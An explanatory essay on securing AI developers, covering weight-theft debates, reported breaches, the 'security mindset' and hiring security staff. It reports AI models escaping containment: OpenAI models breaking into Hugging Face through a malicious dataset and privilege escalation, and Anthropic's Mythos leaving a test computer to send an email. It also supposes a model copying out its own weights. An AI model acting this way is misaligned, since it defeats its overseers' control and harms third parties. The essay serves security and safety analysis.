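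The objection is more convincing when applied to news of a rival's progress than to copies of its work. A company could in principle publish how capable its systems are and still guard the weights, so good security need not leave rivals uncertain. But publication would reassure them only if they believed it, and a suspicious state might trust its own spies more.

In *Hot Take*, Jordan argued more broadly that securing AI labs might make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Each improvement in security brings the second situation closer. Jordan noticed a problem with this reasoning, which implies that investors would avoid AGI companies while states can steal their models. OpenAI had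 just raised $40 billion. The most likely explanation is that a developer can earn plenty from customers before or even after a theft. If so, slightly better security adds little to the incentive to race. Jordan also left misuse out of the argument, and accepted that people who mainly worry about it have a much stronger case for security.

### The objection that developers published their research anyway

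When Ladish and Heim wrote their essay, it was reasonable to ask what there was to steal, because, as a commenter pointed out, most AI research was public and outsiders quickly reproduced much of what companies held back. Open versions of GPT-3 and of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 already existed. One of the two agreed that leading labs published a lot, and thought it was irresponsible of many of them. But he had seen publishing habits change since 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the weights of GPT-2, and expected the change to continue as models became more powerful.

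DasSarma saw the same trend. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 over the internet and kept the weights. She told 80,000 Hours that academics would find it hard to give up their culture of sharing, but that the most advanced work was moving to companies because academics could not afford the computing power. The leading developers did become more secretive, so the objection is now much weaker for them, though it still applies to companies that give their best models away.

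Even in 2024, the damage from the theft of a model might have been modest. Daniela Amodei told the *New York Times* that year that Anthropic's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Ladish also thought the models of the time were not capable enough for a theft to be catastrophic. The warnings were meant to help developers prepare for later models.

### The OpenAI intrusion and later incidents

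The same *New York Times* story, which ran in July 2024, revealed a break-in that none of these essays had been able to cite. According to the version in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Two anonymous sources gave this account.

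If the executives were right about the hacker, someone near the bottom of RAND's scale had obtained technical secrets from a leading developer, which fits Ladish and Heim's claim that cheap attacks might work. About 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the newspaper story, which fits DasSarma's suspicion that victims keep quiet. The breach does not show that the weights were easy to steal.

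People inside OpenAI disagreed about what the break-in meant. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information, but he said the firing was politically motivated. A spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to his departure, that he had mischaracterised the company's security, and that OpenAI had dealt with the incident before he joined. Its head of security, Matt Knight, said it had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that protecting the weights would take years of preparation, but that developers already needed to protect their algorithmic secrets, the kind of information the hacker had taken.

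Other cases from 2024 support the forecast that outsiders would target developers. Fortune (2024) reported that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to OpenAI staff. OpenAI said its existing controls blocked the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. That is to the company's credit, but such emails require fewer resources than most attacks a state could try. Email filters also cannot stop insider theft, such as that alleged when prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm.

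By 2026 AI developers had suffered some kinds of loss that the essays had hardly discussed. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract its Claude model's abilities, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Someone using this method asks the model huge numbers of questions as a customer and trains another model on the answers, without ever accessing the weights. Anthropic also published 500,000 lines of its own source code because of a packaging error.

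DasSarma's concern about sandboxes was one of the most accurate warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data processing. The models then gained more privileges and moved through the company's internal systems. The warning about suppliers also gained support when Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved the same outside testing company.

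None of these incidents involved the theft of a closed frontier model's finished weights. Ladish had said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, and the public record neither confirms nor refutes this. He noted that leaked lists of the NSA's targets contain many operations that never became public. The record is also incomplete because, as KQED reported in July 2026, no law required AI developers to disclose containment failures such as OpenAI's, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen to.

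Ladish's guess about security levels has held up better. In December 2026, Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's SL3. Ladish had put most labs below SL3 almost three years earlier. Either the two companies had not climbed a full level since then, or his guess had been too high.

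## The security mindset in alignment writing and in security work

When Ladish and Heim urged alignment researchers to learn the security mindset, the phrase already had two uses. Security professionals used it for the habit of noticing how someone could abuse a system. Some alignment writers had borrowed it for a way of reasoning about AI that might cause harm without an outside attacker. If these are the same skill, the AI safety community already had people with a head start in security work; otherwise, it had to look for them elsewhere.

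### Schneier's ant farm

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how someone could make them fail. He recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the maker could post some. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He also described a student who collected her car from a garage by giving only her surname and wondered who else could have driven it away.

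Several engineers objected in the comments that they study failure too. Another reader replied that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people plan for attackers, such as burglars, who look for the weakest door.

Schneier suspected that the mindset is far harder to teach than a subject like cryptography, though he called this speculation. Colin Percival disagreed within days in *Security is Mathematics*, arguing that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions. Some computer science teachers try to teach the mindset directly. At the University of Washington, Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* gives students marks for posting their own observations. These teachers think practice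 helps, but their courses don't show how much it helps students who lack a natural aptitude.

### Yudkowsky's distinction

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017, the month he drew up his list of conditions for a responsible AGI project. It divides the security mindset into two skills. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The deeper skill is to find the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

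His main example is a computer that must check users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that an intruder will read the password file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. He then thinks of encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else. He could hide seven keys in seven places, but this adds little, because an intruder who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven. The extra code may even contain the flaw that lets the intruder in.

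The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. Nobody can feasibly reverse the function, so an intruder who copies the file still has nothing to type at the login screen. The designer no longer has to assume that the file is unreadable. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence.

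In a comment on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* on LessWrong, a forum for writing about reasoning and AI, a former security consultant pointed out that hashing passwords leaves many other assumptions in place. A thief with the hashes can guess passwords at leisure, hashing each guess until one matches. The consultant thought this would defeat any password chosen from fewer than about 35 trillion equally likely possibilities. The website also receives the real password at each login, and a fault in its software could expose it then. Cryptographers had already found deeper solutions, which let users prove they know a password without sending it, but websites weren't adopting them. The consultant blamed web designers who wanted attractive login forms and firms that sold the existing security certificates.

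Yudkowsky took another example from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies that did not want replies to their emails used a made-up return address at donotreply.com. Then somebody registered that domain and received the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid might have dismissed this attack as unlikely, but someone with the deeper skill would not have needed to estimate the odds, because they would have avoided sending private mail to an address they did not control.

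### Why an optimiser resembles an attacker

Yudkowsky wanted to apply this way of thinking to AGI, even though it might face no human attacker. His argument depends on the way rare faults are discovered. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of triggering the fault. Testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly miss it for far longer than the age of the universe. An attacker who understands the program might find one of the bad inputs in an afternoon.

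The search is the important part of this example, whoever or whatever carries it out. An optimiser is a process that looks through many possibilities for ones that score well on some measure. Training an AI model is one such process, and a trained model may itself search for ways to complete a task. If a harmful option scores well, a powerful search may find it even when the designers never thought of it. Ordinary testing gives little warning of this because it samples the usual cases.

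Yudkowsky described a discussion about an AGI left running overnight, in which the other person thought it was unlikely to improve very fast. Yudkowsky replied that safety should not depend on that guess. The program should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. He also wanted operators to approve each new method before the system uses it, so that nobody has to react in time to stop a bad one. These designs still depend on the measurement and the stop working, but people can test those more easily than they can predict the speed of AI progress.

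He published the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the next day. In it, the philanthropist has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and the company's head plans to think about security once the prototype works. The philanthropist asks whether an adviser could fix this, and the security professional says no, because an adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure. A project this new would need experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, perhaps three of them, including a cofounder. It would also take at least two years longer or 50% longer than a careless rival, whichever is less. These are a fictional character's estimates, but Ladish later raised a similar worry that a cautious developer will fall behind.

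The title refers to how advice changes a project's chances. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they become 200,000 to 1, and the project almost certainly still fails. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. On this view, security expertise helps most in organisations that already take security fairly seriously.

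Yudkowsky also thought that leaders who lack the skill cannot recognise it in others, so they hire people who merely sound concerned. A commenter on the sequel gave the counterexample of a large medical equipment company that made a loyal software manager its head of security and paid for training, consultants and trips to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real specialists. This is one person's anecdote, but it suggests that an organisation can learn to recognise expertise over a few years.

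### What security teams do all day

Much of a security team's work is less ingenious than Yudkowsky's examples. The team keeps an asset inventory, a list of the machines, accounts and data it has to protect. It writes a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Access controls determine which people and programs can open each file. Staff install patches, the fixes that suppliers issue for known flaws. They also log network activity and have an incident response plan, which lists whom to call and what to shut down when the logs show an intruder. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky called this kind of work "blocking and tackling", meaning measures that everyone knows a company needs but that are hard to carry out.

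A commenter on the first dialogue, who had recently taken a computer security class, thought that most breaches come from neglecting these basics. After a major data breach, one of the commenter's employers hired expensive consultants to inspect its code, but it did not set up a security team or train its engineers, and it skipped one of the simplest steps to prevent the same flaw from recurring. Another employer had a security team, but an attacker got in because an engineer had used the standard command for printing text on a web page instead of the company's safe version. Searching the code for the standard command would have revealed the mistake. The commenter also doubted that people either have the mindset or don't, because the class's exam scores had one peak, not two. That is weak evidence, since the exam may have tested knowledge more than mindset.

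Security teams also have to decide what to leave unfixed. Suppose a payments company loses $2 million a year to fraud, and a new system costing $3 million a year would halve the loss. The company would spend $3 million to save $1 million, so it accepts the fraud. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has taken the precautions it chooses to pay for. A commenter on the sequel who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy argued that banks reason this way and are often right to do so.

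Schneier also warned, in a 2010 article for CNN, that worst-case thinking causes its own kind of blindness. But the budget calculation works for card fraud because the losses are limited and the bank can repay its customers. A developer cannot recover stolen weights, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

### A server holding model weights

Suppose a developer keeps a finished model on a server, where it answers customers' questions. The weights take up one terabyte, and 40 employees have accounts on the server. The table shows how someone might approach its security in each of the three ways.

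| Approach | What it asks | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paranoia | How might a thief get in? | Disables USB ports, adds a login check, blocks known file-sharing sites | The thief uses a route that nobody listed |
| Removing assumptions | What has to be true for the weights to be safe, and can we stop relying on it? | Limits how fast any data can leave the server | The limit has a flaw, or someone carries out the disks |
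| Operational practice | What do we have, who can reach it, and what can we afford to fix? | Lists every copy, closes spare accounts, installs patches, watches logs, rehearses a shutdown | Managers accept a risk that is larger than they think |

The limit on outgoing data is useful because it slows any thief, whether a foreign spy, a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen password. Text takes up little space, so 200 kilobytes a second might be enough to serve the customers. At that speed, copying one terabyte would take 58 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The team no longer has to assume that all 40 account holders are honest and careful, though it still has to notice the theft within 58 days.

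A clever security design depends on routine work. Somebody must read the logs, and somebody must have the authority to shut down a profitable server at three in the morning. The inventory may also turn up a copy of the weights that a researcher left on a test machine where the design's limits don't apply. The team might decide that it cannot afford to check every chip for tampering by the manufacturer, in which case it would record this as a residual risk and ask an executive to accept it.

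An alignment researcher would add that the model itself might try to copy its weights elsewhere. The threat model must then include a program that the team trusted to read the weights. The limit on outgoing data still helps, since it applies to the model as well as to human thieves, but closing spare employee accounts would do much less to stop the model.

### Lessons from a security veteran

In the 2022 post *Security Mindset*, LessWrong user elspood, who had worked in offensive and defensive security since 2000, defended the comparison between security and alignment. Elspood had tested the same organisation's website every year and kept finding the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into its pages. Each year the organisation blocked only the code elspood had used the year before. The proper fix was to make the website treat all visitor input as text to display, never as code to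 run. Elspood wrote that a list of known attacks is mostly backward-looking, because an intelligent attacker will find one that is not on it.

elspood recommended keeping lists of known failures. The software industry needed many examples before most of it understood the proper fix, and alignment researchers might not get many real examples before a disaster.

The post also gave advice for organisations. For every new feature, elspood asked developers to write at least three "abuser stories" describing how someone could misuse it. In elspood's experience, most engineers found the mindset hard to acquire, but one or two "champions" in a team greatly improved the results. Leaders' support for security was the best predictor of how many security flaws an organisation's software had. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it. elspood also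 gave the discouraging example of the retailer TJX, whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. All this comes from one person's career, with no figures to check, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that authority matters as much as insight.

One of elspood's technical claims held up less well. elspood wrote that real assurance requires formal proofs, and that the halting problem, a theorem about what programs can't determine about other programs, makes such proofs impossible. In the discussion under *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a commenter replied that the theorem only rules out a checker that gives the right verdict on every program. A checker could still approve some programs, reject others and return the rest for changes. elspood accepted this and agreed that developers could in principle prove many security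 properties, though doing so would be very hard.

### The objection that machine learning is different

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to alignment. To show how forgiving machine learning is, he noted that researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, whereas swapping the steps of an encryption method usually ruins it. They can also double a model's size without redesigning it, and larger models are often more robust.

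Pope's main objection was that training has no adversary. Attackers will study a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks and soon exploit the remaining 1%, but the training process will not change to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope agreed that users try to trick finished models, but he thought a model, like a person, could have good values without being immune to every trick. He also pointed out that a successful break-in is usually obvious, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether an experiment has broken anything.

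Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2017 by saying that the danger comes from optimisation and does not require an enemy. His reply works only if training tends to favour harmful results. A search can find very strange solutions that are harmless, and it does not adapt to a defence as a burglar would. Another LessWrong commenter similarly argued that claims about how advanced AI will behave may justify using the security mindset, but that the mindset is not evidence for those claims.

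Yudkowsky replied to Pope that the piece was rather long and asked for its strongest point. Matthew Gray, another alignment writer, answered in more detail. He thought the important difference was whether a system can think back, and that anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens when the AI thinks about it. Pope agreed that the security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists, but he wanted researchers to concentrate on not creating one. He and Gray still disagreed about how often training would produce an adversary.

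Later events are good evidence for the point they agreed on, that people who contain and monitor AI should think like security professionals. During training, Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated test computer, got online and sent an email, according to 80,000 Hours. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. In both cases, models found a route that their developers had not intended to leave open, as an attacker would. These incidents are much weaker evidence about whether training usually gives models bad values, which was Pope's subject.

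### Whether the skill carries over

Security knowledge is clearly useful for containing AI. 80,000 Hours observed in its 2026 review that much early research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, had missed useful ideas from sandboxing. Its advisers thought most security professionals could learn the necessary AI background on their own or on the job. This is the judgement of career advisers rather than people who defend a developer's systems, but the sandboxing example supports it.

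The benefit for research on training AI to have good values is less certain. Even elspood called alignment "oblique or orthogonal" to software security in many ways and could imagine someone solving alignment first.

The case for alignment researchers moving into security rests on Schneier's guess that the mindset is harder to teach than the technical material. If he is right, a researcher who already has the mindset has less left to learn than someone who knows only the technical material. 80,000 Hours takes the opposite view, that security skills take most people longer to build than knowledge of AI. The server example supports 80,000 Hours' view. A newcomer might think of limiting the outgoing data, but would need experience to find the forgotten copy, set up the logs and know which alarms to ignore. Yudkowsky also warned readers that being able to think of clever attacks did not mean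 they had the deeper skill.

The shared phrase "security mindset" may have made this gap harder to see. The dialogues describe a rare talent, and their heroes question assumptions that nobody else has noticed. Readers who enjoyed this kind of thinking could easily conclude that they were suited to security, and the community could come to value brilliant sceptics over people who are good at patching systems and keeping inventories. The phrase probably also helped by giving alignment researchers a reason to take security professionals seriously as colleagues. Both effects are inferences from what people wrote, since none of these writers describes a hiring decision in which the phrase was decisive.

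The evidence is firmer that people who used the phrase wanted different recruits. In 2022 Ladish and Heim asked the community to prioritize protecting AI developers from theft. In the discussion of elspood's post the same year, elspood wanted to attract people skilled at breaking things to test alignment proposals, and doubted that software security was essential to human survival. elspood also thought that people working on software reliability unrelated to alignment might need to switch to alignment. A security engineer who read both could have concluded that AI needed the security mindset without knowing whether to apply for a job protecting model weights or leave security for alignment work.

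## What people who tried to hire security staff reported

The push for security careers assumed that AI developers could not easily hire the experts they needed. Several people in the AI safety community reported that they had tried and failed to find such an expert, or had heard developers complain of the same trouble. These accounts describe the experiences of particular employers and don't establish how common the problem was.

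### Open Philanthropy's search

Open Philanthropy began a preliminary search for a full-time security expert in February 2018. The expert would judge which protective measures were feasible and how far they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and bring more security specialists into work on global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone by the time Zabel and Muehlhauser described the search sixteen months later.

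People who tried to hire security staff gave the seven reasons in the table. The right-hand column is an inference about how much each reason would apply to a large AI developer.

| Reason given in 2019 | Would it apply to a large developer? |
|---|---|
| Security was a "seller's market", so hiring top people took a lot of time and money | Yes, though a developer has more money |
| Strong candidates could run large teams on interesting projects elsewhere, for six or seven figures | Less, because a developer can offer similar work and pay |
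| The job would bring little prestige or career advantage | Hardly, now that AI companies are famous |
| The job was varied and matched no standard role, which put off cautious candidates | No, developers advertise standard roles |
| Open Philanthropy knew little about the field, so it struggled to attract and judge candidates | At first, until the company has a good head of security |
| The person would see sensitive information and learn where systems were weak | Yes, probably more so |
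| Organisations funded by Open Philanthropy might feel obliged to work with its hire despite misgivings | No |

Of these reasons, only the seller's market and the caution about access apply strongly to other employers. The rest arose mostly because the employer was a small funder with an unusual vacancy.

Open Philanthropy had difficulty judging candidates partly because it needed someone who knew the field to assess them, and that was the kind of person it was trying to hire. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that if more people who shared their concerns went into security, some would become trusted advisers who could assess others.

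Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say how many people applied, what the job paid or whether anyone turned it down. They had at least some candidates, because they reported what candidates had told them about the market. The search could have failed because good candidates refused the job or because Open Philanthropy was too unsure of them to offer it. A higher salary would help only with the first problem.

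### Karnofsky's account

In the 2023 interview that 80,000 Hours later republished, Karnofsky said of the same search, "I've never seen such a hiring nightmare in my life." When he asked a security professional to look out for possible recruits, the professional laughed, because everyone asked for that. The good people already had exciting jobs that paid a huge amount for very little work. Karnofsky said this conversation was fairly representative. He did not say how the search ended.

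Karnofsky's story is more vivid than the 2019 essay, but both concern the same vacancy, so they are evidence of only one failed search. He was answering the objection he heard most often. People accepted that alignment was a strange problem that needed strange people, but they asked why AI companies didn't just hire the best security staff, since security was an established profession. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had tried to hire security staff would describe the same nightmare. He also argued, as he had in his blog post, for hiring years ahead, because a company can't add security at the last minute.

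The argument for starting early is sound regardless of what happened to Open Philanthropy, but it is little help in deciding where the staff should come from, since a developer could start early with engineers from Google.

Karnofsky acknowledged that AI might one day become so important that developers could hire all the best security people and would prioritize doing so. In 2023, he thought they were not even close to that point.

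### What developers told outsiders

When 80,000 Hours made information security a priority career path in April 2023, it wrote that it had spoken to many people at key organisations, particularly AI labs, who often described security roles as very important but hard to fill. Many of these organisations also wanted recruits who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe.

80,000 Hours' account is better evidence about developers than Open Philanthropy's search, but it is second-hand. 80,000 Hours did not name the labs, count the vacancies or say which jobs went unfilled. It was recommending the career in the same post, and employers have an incentive to ask a career adviser for more applicants. The two sources were also connected, since Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

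Later in 2023, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts. They wrote to 54 and 19 replied. Asked which groups they would like the field to reach out to more, the respondents put information security experts first, ahead of machine-learning academics and promising doctoral students. The organisers warned that the answers represent experts whom experienced staff at the centre already knew. Those invited worked at places such as Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind, so some may have had the same failed searches in mind. Wanting more security experts in the field also doesn't mean that a respondent had tried and failed to hire one.

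DasSarma, who worked at Anthropic, was more encouraging. She told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that some people wrongly thought they were unqualified for jobs like those at Anthropic. She said the company wanted people who directed their own work and learned fast, and that a strong software engineer could pick up the machine learning. But Anthropic's security team that year was still only two part-timers, Ladish and one other person.

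### Whether security staff need to worry about catastrophe

Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2023 career review of information security, thought that even when skilled people are available, a developer might do better with ones who share the AI safety community's concerns. Bloomfield argued that standard security advice exists to protect profits and satisfy regulators, so someone who understands an organisation's cause can do far more good there than another recruit.

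A reader on the EA Forum found this surprising and thought the case for the career depended on it. Couldn't an organisation hire ordinary professionals and explain what it was worried about? Bloomfield replied with two examples:

- **The sales policy.** A company with altruistic aims hired contractors to reduce the risk of a break-in that could stop it from achieving its mission. They wrote the sort of security policies that reassure business customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The company had explained its motives clearly. Bloomfield suspected that the contractors found this hard to take in, because many companies only pretend to care about something more than money.
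- **The insurance.** Bloomfield talked to the CISO of a large technology company about the harm the world could suffer if an AI start-up's technology leaked. One of the CISO's recommendations was cyber insurance, so that the start-up would not lose money. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The CISO agreed, but had first pointed out that nobody could sue the start-up over that.

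The contractors misread a client, but a permanent employee might have understood the company after months there, even without sharing its aims. The CISO's case is more informative because the advice was competent by ordinary standards but still missed the harm to outsiders. Yet the CISO accepted the point within one conversation, which suggests that a CISO can learn to consider such harms, as long as somebody at the company raises them and has the authority to insist.

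The reader similarly concluded that if the trouble was that experts didn't "get it", a consultancy could help organisations manage their contractors, and the community would need relatively few people with security skills. Another commenter suggested trying this with one or two organisations before expanding to ten, but also wanted each organisation to have its own head of security, with the power to make decisions and personal responsibility for the results, both of which consultants often lack. Bloomfield accepted that contractors could handle well-defined technical tasks, such as installing a security product, but thought that most security work required judgement about the mission.

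A consultancy makes more sense for a ten-person nonprofit than for a frontier developer, which needs its own staff watching its systems around the clock. At a developer, the people who decide what to protect may need different qualities from the people who protect it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of evidence about hiring, makes a similar distinction in office work between finance and legal staff, whom organisations can usually hire from outside the AI safety community, and programme managers, who usually need to know the field already.

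Karnofsky described one decision where concern for the wider world changes the answer. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, after he had joined Anthropic, he imagined ten companies with similar models. If three of them make theft impossible, a state can steal from one of the other seven, and the world is hardly safer. But if attackers have sabotaged seven companies' models, the world is much better off having three it can trust. He was therefore considering shifting the emphasis from preventing theft to preventing sabotage. A security chief who considered only the company's own losses would have no reason to take other companies' defences into account, but might still reach Karnofsky's conclusion because customers would prefer a model that nobody had tampered with.

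Some first-hand evidence also suggests that experience alone was not enough. A co-author of the 2019 essay told a commenter that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find experienced experts who readily adapted standard security thinking to its unusual threats. How much this matters to developers now depends on the job. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) thought people outside the AI safety community were highly unlikely to work on defences against AI systems that act against their operators. Stopping thieves is more familiar work, and companies have a commercial reason to pay for it.

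80,000 Hours has softened its position. Its 2026 career review lists a focus on catastrophic risk among "a few other things that help", along with being able to work in the United States. On this evidence, a developer needs at least one senior person who thinks about harm to outsiders, but it can hire most of the team for their skill.

### The wider market for security staff

Employers of every kind complained that they could not find enough security staff. In the 2019 conversation with Wiblin, Schneier spoke of hundreds of thousands of unfilled jobs in the United States alone, at all levels of seniority. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of information security analysts to grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Its later projection was 29% between 2024 and 2034, with about 16,000 openings a year, according to Penligent, a company blog that collected the official figures.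 Penligent also cites a count of 514,359 cybersecurity job listings from CyberSeek, which tracks the American market. The two totals differ so much partly because the bureau counts a single occupation while CyberSeek covers a whole field, and neither measures how many employers tried to hire and failed.

For its *CISO Community Pulse on Talent Strategy* (2023), Evanta, which runs networks for executives, asked more than 350 security leaders about hiring. Half said that skilled roles seemed harder to fill. Hiring was a problem for many of them, but far from the severe, universal one that Karnofsky described.

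Some of the shortage may be due to what employers were willing or able to pay. Hiestand (2023) wrote in *Four Takeaways from CISOs on Talent Strategy* that security chiefs often told Evanta it was hard to find skilled workers who could keep up with their needs and "fit into their budgets". An employer who can't find a good engineer for $120,000 may be able to find one for $250,000. The median US salary for an information security analyst was over $100,000 in 2021 and $124,910 in 2024, but the experts whom Open Philanthropy wanted could earn several times that.

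Wiblin asked Schneier why the shortage persisted when the work was interesting and well paid. Schneier answered that designing video games was also interesting and well paid, and that many technical people would rather build things than break them. If he was right, higher salaries would attract some newcomers, but fewer than employers might hope.

Higher pay can also fill one company's vacancies without reducing a country's shortage. Suppose employers want 120 experienced engineers and only 100 exist. An AI developer with five vacancies can double its salaries and hire five engineers away from banks or hospitals. The other employers then have 95 engineers for 115 jobs, so the country is still 20 short. High pay may draw more people into the profession over several years, but it can't quickly increase the number of experienced engineers.

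This weakens part of the 2019 case for retraining. If a developer can outbid other employers, a newcomer who takes a job there may add little to its security, because the developer would otherwise have hired someone from the bank. The bank might benefit most, because it keeps its engineer.

### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky suggested that developers might one day hire the best security staff, and by 2026 they had the money to try. Anthropic advertised for a detection and response engineer with a salary starting at more than twice the 2024 national median for security analysts.

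*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by a fellow in a training programme for people who build up the AI safety field, analysed three years of adverts from 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. Of 645 adverts from six AI developers, 314 (48.7%) were tagged as needing information security skills. At Anthropic the figure was 45.5%. 80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it considers important for the world, so these percentages aren't security's share of all jobs at a developer. The adverts show that companies wanted people with these skills, but not that they couldn't find them. One advert may also cover several posts, and a company may advertise the same post more than once.

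Senior jobs are probably under-represented in job adverts. Employers often said they would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), but they may not advertise such jobs publicly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports strong demand for security skills, but it relies on the 2023 survey and the analysis of job adverts, so it isn't independent evidence.

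The most detailed recent report concerns specialists who catch spies, leakers and disloyal employees. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites counts of these openings by the recruitment data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic had 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026, while OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22 in 2026. Most of the jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000, and the top corporate security chiefs could earn $1 million to $4 million a year including shares. Even so, a former US Secret Service agent said both companies were still failing to find people.

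That claim did not include a count of unfilled jobs, and the companies did fill some. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from the intelligence services, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. Both reports could be true if the companies were adding jobs faster than they could fill them.

OpenAI's job adverts suggest why money might not be enough to hire security staff. In early 2024 it wanted an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000. By late 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, for a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. Because the later job was more demanding, the adverts don't show how much pay had risen for the same person. The clearance requirement also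 rules out most applicants at any salary, since nobody can get a clearance by taking a course. The requirements Huxiu listed cover investigations, forensic evidence and monitoring software, but not the applicant's views on catastrophic risk.

Smaller organisations face a different market from the one Open Philanthropy entered in 2018. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that even nonprofits and small companies can match the pay for ordinary security jobs, while frontier companies "pay a lot". But one of the main shortages Chaver identified is of mid-career security engineers who have worked at frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies. A nonprofit that wants to hire one may now have to outbid an AI developer.

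## Career advice and funding, 2019 to 2026

Karnofsky and others reported that security staff were hard to find. The AI safety community had two main tools for increasing the supply, career advice and grants. In 2019 the advice was for technically minded altruists to retrain in security, but by 2026 it was for experienced security professionals to apply for jobs. The grants are harder to trace because funders rarely published which careers their money supported.

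### From an interest form to a career review

In 2019 most of the practical help came through introductions. Readers of Zabel and Muehlhauser's essay could fill in a form made by 80,000 Hours, whose staff would get in touch if they knew of a suitable job. Effective altruists interested in security also had a Facebook group. In the 2023 interview with Karnofsky that 80,000 Hours republished, Wiblin recommended this group to listeners, along with a book club for people who wanted to learn about security. There seem to be no public figures for how many people filled in the form or how many found jobs through it.

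80,000 Hours offered much fuller advice in 2023, in a career review of information security written by Bloomfield with contributions from Ladish. That April, 80,000 Hours made the field a priority path, ranking it among the highest-impact careers it had researched. It first announced the change in its newsletter, which now has more than 500,000 subscribers.

Bloomfield's review opened with the theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. Russian hackers sent her campaign chair, John Podesta, a fake warning about his Gmail password. An aide told a colleague that the message was "legitimate", and the hackers got about 60,000 emails. The aide later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The story supports Bloomfield's argument that one security worker in the right organisation can matter a great deal. It does not involve AI, and the review covered governments, biology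 researchers and grantmaking foundations as well as AI companies.

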